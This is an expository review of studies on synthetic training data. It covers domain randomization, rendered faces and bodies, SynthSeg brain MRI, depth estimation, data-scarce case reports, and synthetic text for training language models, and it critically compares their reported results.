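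The argument fails if e matters. For example, random textures would ruin a training set for telling snake species apart, because scale patterns help identify the species. Randomization has drawbacks even when e doesn't matter. *A general approach to bridge the reality-gap* (2020) points to long training times and a task that may be harder than necessary, since the network has to handle variation it will never encounter.

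Independence can also be a poor assumption. Tremblay and colleagues placed their cars at random, but real parked cars stand in rows along a street. When required to find nearly all the cars, their detector made more false detections than one trained on a realistic simulation, and they suspected that the missing context was why. Researchers soon moved on to structured domain randomization, as *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) recounts, and stopped assuming that realism was unnecessary.

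The realistic simulation in that comparison was Virtual KITTI, whose makers rendered it to imitate the KITTI photographs as closely as possible. Tremblay and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on each dataset:

| Detector | 100,000 randomized images | 2,500 realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Two detectors scored higher when trained on the randomized images, but the best one scored higher when trained on the realistic images. Because there were 100,000 randomized images and only 2,500 realistic ones, the comparison doesn't establish that variety beats realism. In a separate test, accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 randomized images when the network started from pretrained weights, so most of the 100,000 were probably unnecessary, but 2,500 may have been too few. The researchers also stopped each training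 run when the score on the test photographs stopped rising, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

Training on 6,000 real photographs alone still gave a score of about 96, about 18 points higher than training on the randomized images alone. Training on the randomized images first and then fine-tuning on the photographs gave 98.5.

### Realistic faces and bodies

Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) took the opposite approach in a paper on face analysis, *Fake it till you make it*, which shares its main title with Sariyildiz and colleagues' paper. They used techniques from film effects to make the synthetic images as realistic as possible. They built a model of face shape from 3D scans of 511 people and skin textures from 200 sets of scans. Artists made 512 hairstyles, strand by strand, and 30 outfits. For each image, the program combined a random face, one of 27,000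 expressions, hair, clothes and one of 448 real lighting environments. The method therefore also varies images at random, but only by combining realistic parts. Because the program chose the parts independently, some combinations were unusual.

Rendering 100,000 images took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors, which the researchers price at $7,200, not counting the artists' work. They then trained one network on these images and an identical one on real photographs, to mark 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. The table gives the average error on photographs, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes:

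| Training | Ordinary photographs | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.37 | 5.77 |
| Real, no label adaptation | 3.44 | 5.71 |
| Synthetic | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Synthetic, no clothing | 3.20 | 5.09 |
| Synthetic, no hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 |
| Synthetic, no augmentation | 4.25 | 7.87 |
| Synthetic, no label adaptation | 5.61 | 8.43 |

Training on the synthetic images gave better results than training on the real ones, though the best published method, which was trained on photographs, did better still (2.72 and 4.52). Including hair and clothing helped, but ordinary augmentation helped much more, perhaps because blur, noise and colour shifts add the flaws that clean renderings lack.

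Label adaptation made the largest difference. Human labellers put the jawline where the face ends in the photograph, while the 3D model puts it on the jaw itself, which may be hidden when the head turns. Wood and colleagues trained a small second network to convert predicted points into the dataset's convention. That network takes points rather than photographs as input, but it was trained on predictions paired with human labels, so the method still needs some labelled photographs. Without the conversion, training on the synthetic set gives clearly worse results than training on the real one. Such a disagreement between labelling conventions raises λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, and more realistic images cannot lower λ.

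The second task was face parsing, which assigns every pixel to a part such as the nose or upper lip. On the Helen dataset, with 2,000 real training photographs, synthetic training scored 92.0 and real training 91.6. On LaPa, with about 18,000 real photographs, synthetic training scored 90.1 and real training 90.9. The datasets differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with 100,000 renderings being more useful than 2,000 real photographs and slightly less useful than 18,000. More renderings might not have helped much, since accuracy on the 68 points was already levelling off at 100,000.

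A later Microsoft project extended the approach to whole bodies. Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, rendered 300,000 images of people and trained networks to estimate depth, surface direction and the outline of the person. Their main rival was Sapiens, a family of models that other researchers had pretrained on 300 million real images and then fine-tuned on 500,000 synthetic ones. These are the depth errors on real images, where lower is better:

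| Model | Parameters | Faces | Upper bodies | Full bodies | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens, small | 0.34 billion | 0.179 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.116 |
| Sapiens, large | 2.16 billion | 0.158 | 0.204 | 0.266 | 0.095 |
| DAViD | 0.34 billion | 0.140 | 0.283 | 0.334 | 0.072 |

DAViD beat the Sapiens model of its own size on every test and the much larger Sapiens model on faces and pairs of people. Saleh and colleagues estimate that the computing time for one large Sapiens model would train about 800 DAViD models. Sapiens also learned depth from synthetic images, so the comparison is between detailed synthetic labels and coarser ones combined with pretraining on an enormous number of real images. The test images also show only four people in the first three columns and six in the last.

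DAViD's results were weaker for surface direction. Its average error on upper bodies was 14.0 degrees, compared with 10.7 for the large Sapiens model and 12.5 for the small one. The researchers attribute this to the reference surfaces, which lack fine wrinkles, and found that blurring DAViD's predictions improved the score. But blurring reduced the upper-body error by less than a tenth of a degree, so the missing wrinkles explain little of the difference.

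### Brain scans made from label maps

SynthSeg is the clearest case for variety over realism. In brain MRI, fluid is dark in a T1-weighted scan and bright in a T2-weighted one, so a network trained on T1 scans can't outline brain regions in T2 scans at all. Slice thickness also varies between hospitals. Retraining for each combination of scan type and slice thickness would require experts to draw new outlines by hand, which takes a long time.

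Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, avoid this by starting from the answer. They take a label map, a 3D image in which each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) records which structure it belongs to, and produce a scan to go with it:

1. They rotate, stretch and smoothly warp a randomly chosen label map, which gives a brain of a slightly different shape.
2. For each structure k, they draw a random average brightness μₖ between 0 and 255 and a random spread σₖ between 0 and 35.
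3. They fill every voxel of that structure with a random value from a normal distribution with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ.
4. They add a smooth brightness drift across the image, as real scanners do, and randomly change its overall contrast.
5. They choose a slice direction, spacing and thickness at random, then blur the scan and reduce its resolution to match.
6. They resample the scan to full resolution and train the network to recover the warped label map from it.

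Fluid can be darker than the surrounding tissue in one scan and brighter in the next, and many scans have contrasts that no real scanner would produce. The network trains on a new scan at each of 300,000 steps. Since brightness doesn't identify a structure, the network has to rely on shape, position and the boundaries between regions.

Billot and colleagues used 1,020 label maps, 20 drawn by hand and the rest produced by existing software. For comparison, they trained the same network, with similar augmentation, on the real T1 scans of the same people. The next table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and reference outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column shows the best of three existing methods that adapt to new kinds of scan.

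| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | Best adaptive method | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same source as some of the training scans | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, new source, 8 people | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| T2 | – | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton density | – | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR, slices 5 mm apart | – | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CT, slices 3 mm apart | – | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Training on real scans gave results 0.03 better on scans from the same source. Training on synthetic scans did better on T1 scans from elsewhere, and it also worked on other types of MRI and on CT, which uses X-rays. The first two rows use the same network and the same people, so comparing them isolates the effect of replacing real brightness values with random ones unusually well.

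Software produced the reference outlines for most of the other scans. The software's own Dice scores are only 0.85 to 0.88, so Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good. They also chose the ranges for randomization using real scans from seven people, including some T2 scans, so T2 was not an entirely new scan type. They used no FLAIR, proton density or CT scans for training or tuning.

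A further test shows that the outlines are good enough for research. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and on high-resolution T1 scans the difference between 50 patients and 50 healthy people was 1.38 standard deviations. On coarse FLAIR scans of the same people, SynthSeg's outlines gave a difference of 1.24, while those from one of the adaptive methods gave 0.53.

In ablations comparing realism with variety, Billot and colleagues restricted the synthetic scans to the resolution of the target scans and retrained for each resolution. The Dice score fell by an average of 1.4 points (hundredths), and by 2.6 points when they matched the contrast as well. They attribute these drops to the matched scans being only approximately realistic, and argue that random variation makes the network less dependent on the errors in the approximation. Slightly narrowing the range of variation changed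 nothing, but narrowing it further, which risked excluding brightness values found in real scans, lowered the score by 2.1 points.

Variation in shape mattered even more. Removing the random warping lowered the score by 4.3 points. Results levelled off with five to ten hand-drawn label maps, so warped copies of a few brains were enough for most people. The exception was a group of 30 elderly or ill people with greatly enlarged fluid-filled cavities, for whom adding the 1,000 automatic label maps raised the score by 4.7 points.

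### Exact depth labels for real photographs

People can't label the distance to every pixel in a photograph by hand. Depth sensors can measure it, but they measure hair and glass poorly, and Saleh and colleagues describe their output as noisy. A renderer provides the exact distance. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) describes a way to get this precision without training the final model on rendered images.

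The researchers first train a large teacher network on 595,000 synthetic images from five datasets. The teacher starts from DINOv2, which was trained on real photographs. The teacher then estimates depth in 62 million unlabelled real photographs. Finally, the researchers train smaller student networks on those photographs alone, using the teacher's estimates as labels.

One photograph can't reveal absolute size, since a toy car close to the camera may look just like a real one farther away. The loss therefore allows the whole predicted depth map d̂ to be rescaled and shifted before comparing it with the label d. In the version that Saleh and colleagues use, it is

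loss = mean of (s · d̂ + t − d)² + ω · gradient term

where s and t are the scale and shift that fit best. The gradient term, with weight ω, compares how abruptly depth changes from pixel to pixel, which keeps the edges of objects sharp. *Depth Anything V2* reports that a term of this kind helps greatly with synthetic images, whose labels have sharp edges to learn from. Because some of the teacher's estimates are wrong, training of the students also ignores the tenth of each photograph where the loss is largest.

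The students learn from real photographs, with real textures and a real mix of scenes, so the remaining distribution gap is in the labels. If the teacher consistently misjudges mirrors, the students will probably learn the same mistake, and more photographs won't correct it. The students can train on a large number of images because unlabelled photographs are plentiful. The ImageNet equivalent would be training on real pictures labelled by a model that had learned the classes from renderings.

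The smallest student has 25 million parameters, and *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) used one of the students as a baseline. Depth Anything 3, released in November 2025, still uses a teacher trained on synthetic images to label real ones, but its main model can combine several views of a scene. According to Saleh and colleagues, Depth Pro, a rival from 2025, instead trains first on real images with noisy depth and then on synthetic images with perfect depth. Each approach uses real images for variety and synthetic images for precision.

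### Fractals and structured noise

Procedural patterns, such as the fractals of Kataoka and colleagues, are the least realistic of these images. Learning to classify fractals presumably teaches a network to detect edges, curves and repeated parts, which are also useful in photographs. In 2022 the same group pretrained a vision transformer on images generated from formulas and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% after pretraining on the same number of labelled photographs from a larger version of ImageNet.

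Baradad, Wulff and colleagues compared many kinds of random image in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021). They found that the noise should be varied and share some structural properties with real images, but could otherwise look nothing like them. As with SynthSeg, which regularities the images keep seems to matter most. But the 82.7% came after fine-tuning on more than a million real labelled photographs, so the patterns replaced only the pretraining images.

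### Do exact labels and geometry explain the successes?

The usual explanation for these successes is that people can't easily supply the labels by hand and that the answer depends on geometry more than on texture. The difficulty of labeling explains why synthetic images are worth making, but not why a network trained on them should work on photographs. It also lowers the standard synthetic images have to meet. Wood and colleagues could train a network to mark 679 points on a face instead of 68. No person could label that many points consistently, so there was no training set of real photographs to outperform.

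Geometry better explains why the training transfers. SynthSeg trains on images in which random noise replaces the natural texture of each brain structure, yet it still outlines the structures well. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the smallest gap between real and generated images when they reduced both to depth maps. In Tang and Jia's rendering benchmark, where the task was to name objects in photographs, accuracy stalled at 25%.

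Car detection fits this pattern less well. A car's bounding box depends on its outline, yet Tremblay and colleagues got much better results from real photographs than from renderings. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) similarly reports that, in self-driving applications, fine-tuning on a small real dataset added more than 20 percentage points to a model trained only on synthetic data. It concludes that with traditional graphics, even a few real scenes help more than further work on the synthetic images. The geometry of a street includes how cars park and block one another from view, which accurate car models don't supply.

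DAViD sometimes reads a tattoo or a printed pattern on a shirt as bumps in the surface, because a network infers shape partly from shading, which a pattern can imitate. Training on randomly patterned skin and clothes might fix this, since the formal argument for randomization applies to features that don't affect the right answer. DAViD also misjudges a baby's face next to an adult's hand, taking the large hand to be much closer to the camera. This error reflects a gap in the training data's range of shapes and sizes, as with the enlarged cavities in the brain scans.

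Exact synthetic labels can still follow different rules from the labels in a real test set. Saleh and colleagues found this when they tested their outlines of people on a dataset called P3M, which treated objects held in the hand differently, for example. The error was 14.8 after training on synthetic images, 12.3 after training the same network on P3M's photographs, and 9.1 after training on both in turn. The renderings were evidently useful, but only once the network had learned from real examples what counted as part of the person. The same thing happened with the jawlines.

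### Separating design from the number of images

A finished system's accuracy doesn't show how much the design of its training images contributed, because the makers usually choose the design and the number of images together, as with the 100,000 cartoonish cars and the 2,500 realistic ones. *Depth Anything V2* combines precise synthetic labels with 62 million real photographs and a very large teacher model, so the student models' final score alone doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

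Saleh and colleagues provide two of the comparisons that are needed. They rendered datasets of similar size from two collections of 3D body scans and trained the same large network on each, using the same settings as for their own dataset. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, they varied only the number of their own images. The errors are for depth on the faces and bodies of four people:

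| What changed | Training images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source, large network | Coarse scans (THuman2.0) | 0.495 |
| Source, large network | Better scans (RenderPeople) | 0.278 |
| Source, large network | DAViD's own | 0.253 |
| Number, smaller network | 60,000 of DAViD's own | 0.324 |
| Number, smaller network | 150,000 of DAViD's own | 0.305 |
| Number, smaller network | 300,000 of DAViD's own | 0.278 |

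Replacing the coarse scans with DAViD's hand-built people halved the error, a far larger reduction than came from using five times as many images. Replacing the better scans reduced the error by only 9%, while using five times as many images reduced it by 14%. Better design therefore helped most when the scans it replaced were poor. Once the data were good, adding images was at least as effective as improving the design further.

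Even when the datasets are the same size, DAViD's images have finer hair, more accurate labels and a different range of people and poses than the scans, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped. Tobin and colleagues came closer to isolating a single choice by varying the number of textures while keeping the number of images fixed.

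## Case reports from fields with little data

Synthetic images appeal most to people who can't get many real ones, such as those who need to recognize injuries, rare animals or uncommon aircraft. Their projects are small, often with very small test sets, but these projects show what happens when someone needs a working model rather than a benchmark result.

### Injuries that were too easy to recognize

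Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) wanted rescue robots to recognize injuries after a disaster (*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*). They had 362 photographs of 211 subjects, either actors in injury make-up or medical manikins. Four hours of preparation and photography typically produced 8 to 16 usable pictures. Each generator they ran themselves made at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 GPU-hours.

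The classifiers had five tasks: detecting severe bleeding, head injuries and torso injuries, and judging whether arms and legs were uninjured, wounded or amputated. For each task, Zhang and colleagues set aside 30% of the subjects for testing and enlarged the training set to 2,000 images per class. They measured macro-recall, the share of each class that the classifier correctly identifies, averaged over the classes. Their baseline was AugMix, an ordinary augmentation method that blends randomly altered copies of a photograph.

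Four of the generators made entirely new images: StyleGAN2, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth (which teaches a diffusion model a new word for what the examples show) and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5. The other methods started from a real photograph. Img2Img adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, while IP-Adapter uses the photograph's features as a prompt. The table shows the change in a ResNet-50's macro-recall compared with AugMix, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published results.

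| Generator | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
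| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks, either here or with a classifier built on DINOv2 features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentation is often the better choice. But the three methods that start from real photographs did best on average, and their images were also closer to the real ones in DINOv2's feature space.

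These averages are fragile. IP-Adapter's average drops from 6.7 to 0.3 when the head injuries are excluded, and each test set has only about 110 photographs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image generation but kept the same test subjects, so their error estimates don't measure how much the results depend on who was in the test set.

A larger share of synthetic images didn't reliably improve recall. With gpt-image-1.5, recall was highest with two synthetic images per real one, the same ratio as in the brain MRI experiment. The best ratio was one with IP-Adapter and five with Img2Img. All three methods gave lower recall at a ratio of ten than at a ratio of one.

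To find out why the gains were limited, Zhang and colleagues hand-picked about 50 good images from each of five generators and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the synthetic images than on matched real ones. Many of the generated injuries were unrealistically clean and well lit, with no dirt over the wound. Zhang and colleagues infer that such images mostly repeat what the classifier has already learned.

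Picking clear images by hand may have exaggerated the difference. How easy the images were also didn't predict whether they would help. DreamBooth and Img2Img produced the easiest images, but when Zhang and colleagues added the hand-picked images to the real ones and applied AugMix to both, the Img2Img images raised recall on four of the five tasks, while the DreamBooth images lowered it on four.

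A second experiment, on telling good welds from defective ones, began with 500 real images per class. AugMix reached a macro-recall of 80.5%, and the generators reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. Training on real images alone gave 77.5%, but the paper describes that baseline as having 2,000 real images per class. If so, replacing 1,500 real images per class with synthetic ones lowered macro-recall by at most about two points. The paper gives no result for training on the 500 real images alone, so it isn't clear how much the synthetic ones contributed.

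### Simulated deer and rare aircraft

In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) had even fewer examples of the class they cared about. Only 44 of their 13,553 training images from camera traps (cameras triggered by passing animals) showed deer, and the classifier missed about 78% of the deer at locations it had not seen in training.

They used game engines to render deer in woodland, with up to 17 animated deer models in different poses and lighting. This is how the errors at new locations changed:

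| Simulated deer added | Errors on deer | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −28% | less than +0.5% |
| 100,000 | −39% | less than +0.5% |
| 1.4 million | −88% | +13% |

The first 120 simulated images helped more than the next 100,000. The large drop at 1.4 million occurred partly because the classifier labeled too many images as deer, since simulated deer outnumbered opossums, the next largest class, by more than 500 to one. Classification of other species became noticeably worse somewhere above 325,000 simulated images.

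When Beery and colleagues repeated the 44 real deer images until they had 100,000, the classifier did worse on deer than with no added images. A bias towards "deer" therefore does not explain the gain from adding 100,000 simulated images, which must have contributed something besides their number.

Varying the pose, the lighting or the deer model affected the result, and varying everything worked best. Night scenes made the largest difference. About half of the real photographs were taken at night, so a classifier trained on simulated deer in daylight learns to treat darkness as evidence against deer. Beery and colleagues recommend giving the simulated images the same ratio of day to night as the real training images.

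A much simpler method worked almost as well. Beery and colleagues cut out the 44 real deer and pasted them onto empty camera-trap photographs. Training on 50,000 of these images and 50,000 simulated ones lowered the error on deer to 36% and raised it by less than 2% for other animals. Some of the pasted images' backgrounds came from the test locations, which gave them an advantage. In *Image compositing is all you need for data augmentation* (2025), compositing also improved an aircraft detector more than images from Stable Diffusion XL or ControlNet did.

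At locations already in the training set, adding simulated deer increased errors on deer. Real deer return to the same spots, so many test photographs there looked almost identical to training photographs, and a classifier could do well by memorizing the training photographs. Anyone testing only at those locations would have concluded that simulation was harmful.

Simulated and real deer formed almost separate clusters inside the network, yet recognition of real deer improved. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) made the simulated deer look more like the photographs, which further improved accuracy at both old and new locations. *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021) reduced the difference between simulated and real deer and also improved accuracy further, with no notable loss on other species.

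The satellite project at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, controlled better for the size of the training set. In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, Van Etten trained a detector to identify 14 Russian and Chinese military aircraft and group all others into a fifteenth class. The training set had 2,087 real aircraft, including only six MiG-29s, and 1,595 rendered ones, mostly of rare types. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed aircraft and false detections.

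Adding the rendered images raised the average score, but it also enlarged the training set by almost half. Van Etten therefore made another set of the same size by adding rotated, shifted and recoloured views of the rarest real aircraft. This worked nearly as well as the rendered images.

The last of seven experiments gave the best result. Its training set combined the real images, the altered real images and rendered images that another network had made to look more like satellite photographs. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best set without rendered images, each with an error of 0.02. Van Etten points out that this gain is only about two standard errors and came after several attempts. Four of the sets contained rendered images, so if their results were independent, luck alone would produce at least one gain this large about one time in seven.

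The gain was much larger for the rarest aircraft. Van Etten reports in *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* that the F1 score for MiG-29s rose more than twentyfold. F1 can't exceed 1, so the original score must have been below 0.05, which means the detector had hardly ever identified one correctly. Location still mattered, as it did for the deer, and the best detector scored 43% higher at airfields in the training set than at new ones.

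### Pages built around a detector's mistakes

Beery et al. and Van Etten knew which classes were rare before they started, whereas Strick van Linschoten (2022) already had a fairly good detector and first had to find out where it failed. *It's raining bboxes* describes this detector, which looks for redactions, the passages that officials cover up before releasing a document. Labelling one page by hand could take 5 to 10 minutes.

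Strick van Linschoten wrote a script that put redactions of random size and colour on real or invented pages, recorded their positions and made some pages look old and photocopied. It produced 2,097 labelled images in about three and a half hours. The number of real labelled pages is less certain, because this post also gives it as 2,097, while one from the following month gives it as a little over 1,200, about half of them without redactions.

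At first, adding the synthetic pages sometimes made the detector worse. The cause, found after a week of debugging, was misplaced labels. With correct labels and equal numbers of real and synthetic pages, the detector scored about 81% on COCO's measure of average precision. An earlier detector trained without synthetic pages had scored almost 80%, although the two may have differed in other settings.

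In *Figuring out why my object detection model is underperforming with FiftyOne* (2022), Strick van Linschoten used a visualization tool to see which redactions the detector missed. Coloured and shaded boxes were common in the data, and the detector found them easily. It often missed white boxes, especially on forms and tables full of other white boxes. Many of these redactions were also small, with several on each page.

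The script then made 300 pages with these features. According to *‘I guess this is what data-centric AI is!’* (2022), another post in the series, these pages raised the score from about 80.5% to 84%. Using larger images raised it to 86%. Strick van Linschoten then removed the thousand or so general-purpose synthetic pages still in the training set, and the score stayed about the same. The post concludes that synthetic images work best when they address a known weakness, and that generic ones may not be worth the time.

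Removing the older images was a useful check that few project reports include. But the posts don't report repeated runs, so some of the 3.5-point gain could be chance. The project also didn't test an extra 300 generic pages, or 300 difficult real ones, for comparison. At 5 to 10 minutes a page, labelling the real ones would have taken 25 to 50 hours.

### From 25 real images per character to 50

The same synthetic images can help one classifier and harm another that has more real data. Catanzarite (2026), in *Generative Augmentation in Sparse Data Regimes*, studied this with 15 handwritten Chinese characters. A generative adversarial network learned to draw the characters, and its second network, the critic, scored how realistic each drawing looked. Catanzarite added either a random selection of the drawings or the ones with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy over five runs:

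| Training images | 25 real per character | 50 real per character |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| + 1 random drawing per real image | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| + 4 random drawings per real image | 78.8% | 86.4% |
| + 1 top-scoring drawing per real image | 77.9% | 87.6% |
| + 4 top-scoring drawings per real image | 79.0% | 86.5% |

With 25 real images per character, adding synthetic images raised the classifier's accuracy by up to 7.2 points, or 43% of the accuracy it lost when Catanzarite halved the real data. With 50 real images per character, every synthetic set lowered accuracy. Selection by the critic added only 0.3 points on average.

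Catanzarite's first experiment used random drawings with 50 real images per character, and accuracy fell. The second used selected drawings with 25 real images per character, and accuracy rose. Catanzarite nearly concluded that the selection made the difference, but the full grid showed that the amount of real data was responsible. In a plainer account, *Teaching a machine to read Chinese*, Catanzarite adds that even the selected drawings looked rough, with broken strokes and smears.

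The gain may be smaller for someone who has only 25 real images per character. Catanzarite trained the generator on 50 per character and used it unchanged when the classifier had 25, so the drawings may have contained information from the 25 images withheld from the classifier. Classifiers given four drawings per real image also trained for five times as many steps. The study did not compare the drawings with shifted or rotated copies of the real characters.

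Fifty images per character is a small dataset by most standards, so the point at which synthetic images become harmful will differ between tasks. That point also depends on the generator. In a pilot run with 50 real images per character, drawings from a generator trained for 100 passes instead of 500 lowered accuracy by 11 points.

### What the successes share, and what is missing

The clearest gains came where real examples were scarcest: 44 deer, six MiG-29s and 25 images of each character. But scarcity also makes it harder to train a generator, as the injury photographs show. Rendering avoids this problem because people supply the missing knowledge. An artist knows how a deer's legs bend, and Strick van Linschoten knew what a form looks like. SynthSeg similarly needed only a few hand-drawn brain maps because its designers specified how the scans should vary.

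Knowing what the model gets wrong matters as much. Beery and colleagues learned that night scenes were important, and Strick van Linschoten found the white boxes. Zhang and colleagues varied age, gender and background in their prompts for gpt-image-1.5, but the pictures lacked the dirt, poor light and awkward camera angles of the real ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the prompts specified those conditions. An automated search for hard examples might find some of these conditions, but only if the generator can draw them correctly.

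These cases can't show how often the approach succeeds, because people are less likely to write about projects that failed. Van Etten reported all seven experiments, but a report of only the best one would have looked much more convincing. The cases also use different tasks, models and scores, so their gains can't be averaged.

*Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) describes a classifier trained to spot animals in poor health using 553 synthetic images and no real ones. As a control, 160 of the images were "shams" showing healthy animals, so the classifier could not treat every synthetic image as a sick animal. On 70 real photographs, it would rank a randomly chosen suspect animal above a healthy one about 85% of the time. But the 25 photographs of suspect animals came from online forums and the 45 of healthy ones from a research collection, so differences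 between the two sources may have affected the score.

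## Evidence from synthetic text and from repeated training on model output

Developers of language models also train on generated examples and face the same choice between making more examples and making different ones. Text has an advantage over images for experiments because a program or another model can often check whether a generated answer is correct.

### More answers or more questions

A large "teacher" model can write worked answers to exam questions for a smaller "student" model to train on. *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to enlarge the training set: fixed-source synthesis, in which the teacher answers the same questions again, and source expansion, in which someone adds questions or finds a better teacher. Earlier scaling studies mostly used source expansion. For example, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*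 (2025) turned a growing pool of web documents into mathematics problems.

Guo and colleagues model the first route as a collection of skills. The student picks up a skill if at least one training answer shows it. If a skill appears with probability q in each round of answers, the chance that it is still missing after r rounds is (1 − q)^r. A skill with q = 0.5 is almost certain to appear within five rounds, while one with q = 0.01 is still missing after 32 rounds 72% of the time. The common skills therefore arrive quickly, and the remaining gap consists of rare ones. If the number of rare skills follows a power law, the average over all skills gives

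P(r) ≈ P∞ − A · r^(−α)

Here P(r) is the student's accuracy with r answers per question, P∞ is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher, and A and α are constants. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of answers halves the gap between the student's accuracy and the ceiling. Skills with q = 0 never appear in the teacher's answers, no matter how many it writes, so they limit the student in the same way that missing kinds of image limit a model trained on a generator's output.

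To test this, Guo and colleagues took 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from a graduate-level benchmark. The teacher answered each question until it had 32 correct answers, and the student trained on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them. The table shows the students' accuracy on new questions for the two largest settings:

| Teacher | Student | Maths, 16 answers | Maths, 32 answers | Physics, 16 answers | Physics, 32 answers |
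|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

The last doubling of the number of answers added at most 0.9 points with Qwen2.5-72B, the weaker teacher, and 1.6 to 2.6 points with DeepSeek-V3.1. The choice of teacher mattered more than the number of answers, since 16 answers from DeepSeek always beat 32 from Qwen.

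When Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to the results for up to 16 answers, it predicted the results for 32 with an average error of 0.45 points. A straight line on a logarithmic axis has no ceiling, and its average error was 0.54 points. So the ceiling is visible in the data for the weaker teacher, but for DeepSeek it comes more from the theory than from the data. Every student also made the same number of passes through its training set, so students given more answers trained for more steps, which may explain part of their gains.

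The next comparison avoids that problem by fixing the total number of training examples. At the largest budget, about 14,700 mathematics examples, student models trained on all the questions with 8 answers each, half the questions with 16 answers each, or a quarter with 32. Using all the questions was best for physics at every budget. For mathematics, it made no difference at small budgets and was best at large ones. In another test, which started with 80,000 or 160,000 mixed science questions with one answer each, adding more answers per question barely helped, while adding new questions raised accuracy steeply.

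New questions helped only if they were real rather than written by a model. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek write about four new questions from each original. Students trained on these did better than students trained on the originals with the same number of answers per question, but they also had four times as many examples. When the total number of examples was equal, resampling the original questions worked better. DeepSeek also wrote the reference answers to its new questions, and some of those may have been wrong.

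Other ways of varying or selecting the teacher's answers did no better. Guo and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), gave the teacher different personas, chose the most dissimilar answers, and had a model correct failed attempts. Across eight such variants in mathematics, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 0.35.

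These results suggest that clever generation doesn't always beat generating more data. Some image experiments are consistent with this. Adamkiewicz and colleagues gained more from new captions than from reusing old ones, and Bartkowiak and colleagues gained more from captions of real photographs than from invented descriptions.

But an image generator's settings can matter far more than the sampling temperature did here, as the large gains from turning off guidance show. The teachers' answers were probably varied enough already, while image generators at their default settings produce pictures that are much too alike. The text experiments also never used the student's mistakes to decide what to generate, as Deliberate Practice does with a classifier. And several successful image methods are really source expansion, because they give the generator something it didn't have before, as when a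 designer adds night scenes to a renderer or fine-tunes an editor on 14 pairs of camouflage pictures. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore much stronger evidence against reworking the same material than against designing data with new knowledge.

### Rephrased web pages and invented textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens (word pieces). The natural text came from CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like English; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web.

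| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rewriting | About the same | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | About the same | About 50% at small scale, falling towards 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | Often below 5% at small scale, then higher |

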